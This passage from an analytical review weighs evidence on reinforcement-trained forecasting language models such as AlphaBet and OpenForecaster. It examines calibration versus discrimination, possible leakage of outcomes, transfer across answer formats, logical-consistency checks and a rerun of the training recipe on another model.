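Both models read identical articles, so better searching cannot explain AlphaBet's lead of about 0.06. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also benefited from AlphaBet's articles, so that gain doesn't depend on habits shared by AlphaBet's searching and reading. But the experiment cannot distinguish a useful article from a leaked one. If AlphaBet had learned to find articles with wrong dates, those articles would also have helped every model that read them.

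The experiment also doesn't show how much of the reporting gain comes from calibration and how much from discrimination. Ye and colleagues use Murphy's split, which separates the two, only to study reward normalisation. Fitting a calibration correction to the untrained reader's forecasts on the training events would show how much of the 0.06 remains.

### The advantage without evidence

AlphaBet scored 0.035 better than its base model even when neither had any articles. The simplest explanation is that AlphaBet was less overconfident. The base model would have scored 0.030 better by giving every option an equal chance. If its forecasts were slightly better than random, moving them only part of the way towards equal chances would have improved its score even more, plausibly by the whole 0.035.

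AlphaBet may also have better priors, meaning the probabilities it starts from for different kinds of event. Its 1,028 training events came from Polymarket, like the test events, so it could have learned from them which kinds of option usually win there. Finally, it may have learned facts from the training period, but its lead was larger when both models had articles, which is evidence against this being the main explanation.

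A developer could separate these effects by correcting the untrained model's overconfidence and then repeating the test on much later events. Facts from the winter of 2025–26 would be less useful for predicting those events, but general priors would still help. Testing on questions from another platform would show whether the priors hold outside Polymarket.

Ye and colleagues count the 0.035 as part of the reporting gain and suggest that AlphaBet's additional lead with articles, about 0.024, comes from making better use of what it reads. That may be right, but the untrained model could also become more overconfident when it has articles to cite, in which case some of the 0.024 would come from calibration too.

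### New sources, formats and subjects

If a model has learned a general skill, it should also improve on questions unlike those it trained on. OpenForecaster's test on unseen news outlets rules out patterns specific to the training outlets as the explanation for its improvement. Other people wrote the 86 FutureX questions, so those also rule out patterns specific to the question-writing method. On FutureX, the model had the highest accuracy by a large margin and a Brier score close to the best.

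OpenForecaster's result on FutureX could also be due to chance or to more recent knowledge. The test had only 86 questions, so each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Chandak and colleagues compared OpenForecaster only with models released before April 2025, but it had trained on outcomes up to that month, so it may have had more recent knowledge than some of them.

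The gains carried over poorly between answer formats. Training on yes-or-no questions hardly improved Qwen3-8B's free-form score, and training only on free-form questions did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues therefore added 2,000 Metaculus questions to OpenForecaster's training set, and found that they had to put them in separate batches to get good results. Much of what the model learned seems to be how to answer a particular type of question, since a better understanding of events should have helped somewhat in both formats.

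The trained model's calibration also improved on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and on two sets of exam-style questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Leaked news outcomes and patterns in news questions are unlikely to explain this, because none of these tests involves future events. But a model that was overconfident on all kinds of questions would improve on all of them if it learned to state lower probabilities, which doesn't require any ability to predict events.

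In their biology experiments, Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of three subjects and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the fully trained model's Brier performance when one subject was held out, but only 26% when another was. When they split the score, calibration had transferred to the new subject but discrimination had not. The model had learned a suitable range of probabilities without learning which hypotheses should get the high ones. Discrimination might transfer better between news questions, which have more in common with each other than gene experiments and population studies do. Still, better calibration on an unfamiliar test is weak evidence that a model has become better at predicting events.

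### Logical consistency

Chandak and colleagues check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, the probability that two events both happen should not exceed the probability of either one. The questions cover events up to 2028, so most of the outcomes could not have leaked.

The published figures for how much training improved consistency differ. The paper's main text gives 44% on the arbitrage measure, which is based on what a trader could gain from contradictions in the forecasts, and 19% on a second measure called frequentist. The paper's appendix and the team's forum post, *OpenForecaster*, both give 15% and 4%. Averaging the ten checks in the appendix produces the same two numbers, so these are the figures to use.

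| Check | Change in arbitrage violations | Change in frequentist violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two events happen | −75% | −42% |
| One event implies another | −67% | −39% |
| Reworded question | −33% | −17% |
| At least one of two events happens | −12% | +28% |
| Question and its negation | +46% | +37% |
| Average of all ten checks | −15% | −4% |

The forum post leaves out three of the ten checks. One of them tests forecasts that at least one of two events will happen, and results on that check got worse on the second measure.

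The worse result for negation could come from bolder forecasts rather than worse reasoning about opposites. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the fixed Platt correction raised the squared negation error by 61%, although it only moved existing forecasts further from 0.5. Suppose a model gives an event 0.6 and its negation 0.5, which add up to 1.1. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 changes these to 0.67 and 0.5, so the excess over 1 grows from 0.1 to 0.17. Any training that makes hesitant forecasts bolder can have the same effect.

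A model that answers 0.5 to every question never contradicts itself on negations or reworded questions, so Xu and colleagues treat consistency as at most a necessary condition of good forecasting. OpenForecaster's improvements on several consistency checks make it less likely that the model merely reacts to surface wording, but they don't show whether its probabilities are closer to the truth.

### Repeating the recipe on another model

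Chandak and colleagues report that training on their questions also improved Llama and Gemma models, so the recipe is not specific to Qwen3. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning. Part of a gain that large probably comes from learning how to reason through a question and use the supplied articles.

Ye and colleagues' rerun of OpenForecaster's recipe on GLM-4.5-Air improved the score on FutureX (0.612 to 0.583) but worsened it on Forecast-Dojo (0.731 to 0.765). They developed a competing method, AlphaBet, so they had less reason to tune the recipe than OpenForecaster's own developers. But they made a serious attempt, writing 52,183 new questions that resolved between August 2025 and February 2026, keeping the original reward, and using 1,000 questions from March 2026 to choose a checkpoint.

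Ye and colleagues attribute the smaller gains mainly to the retrained model running fewer searches. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since even the difference between the untrained model's articles and AlphaBet's accounted for only 0.011 to 0.016.

On Forecast-Dojo, splitting the leftover probability evenly among the options the model did not name may matter more. Suppose an event has eight options, with true chances of 50% for the favourite, 30% for the runner-up and about 3% for each of the rest. A model that correctly gives the favourite 50% ends up with about 7% on every other option. The even split raises its expected multi-outcome Brier score by about 0.06, which is more than the whole deterioration of 0.034.

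That would also fit the rise in accuracy on Forecast-Dojo from 41.6% to 42.8%, because accuracy depends only on the top answer. On FutureX, the model used the benchmark's own answer format, and 138 of the 343 questions were yes-or-no. The 95% intervals before and after retraining overlap on both benchmarks, and without a paired comparison it is unclear whether either change is more than chance.

The rerun is therefore weak evidence that OpenForecaster's training fails on other models. But it counts against the idea that the training teaches a forecasting skill that works equally well with any answer format and research method. A new test could control for both proposed explanations by asking the retrained model for a probability for every option and giving it the same frozen articles as its base model.
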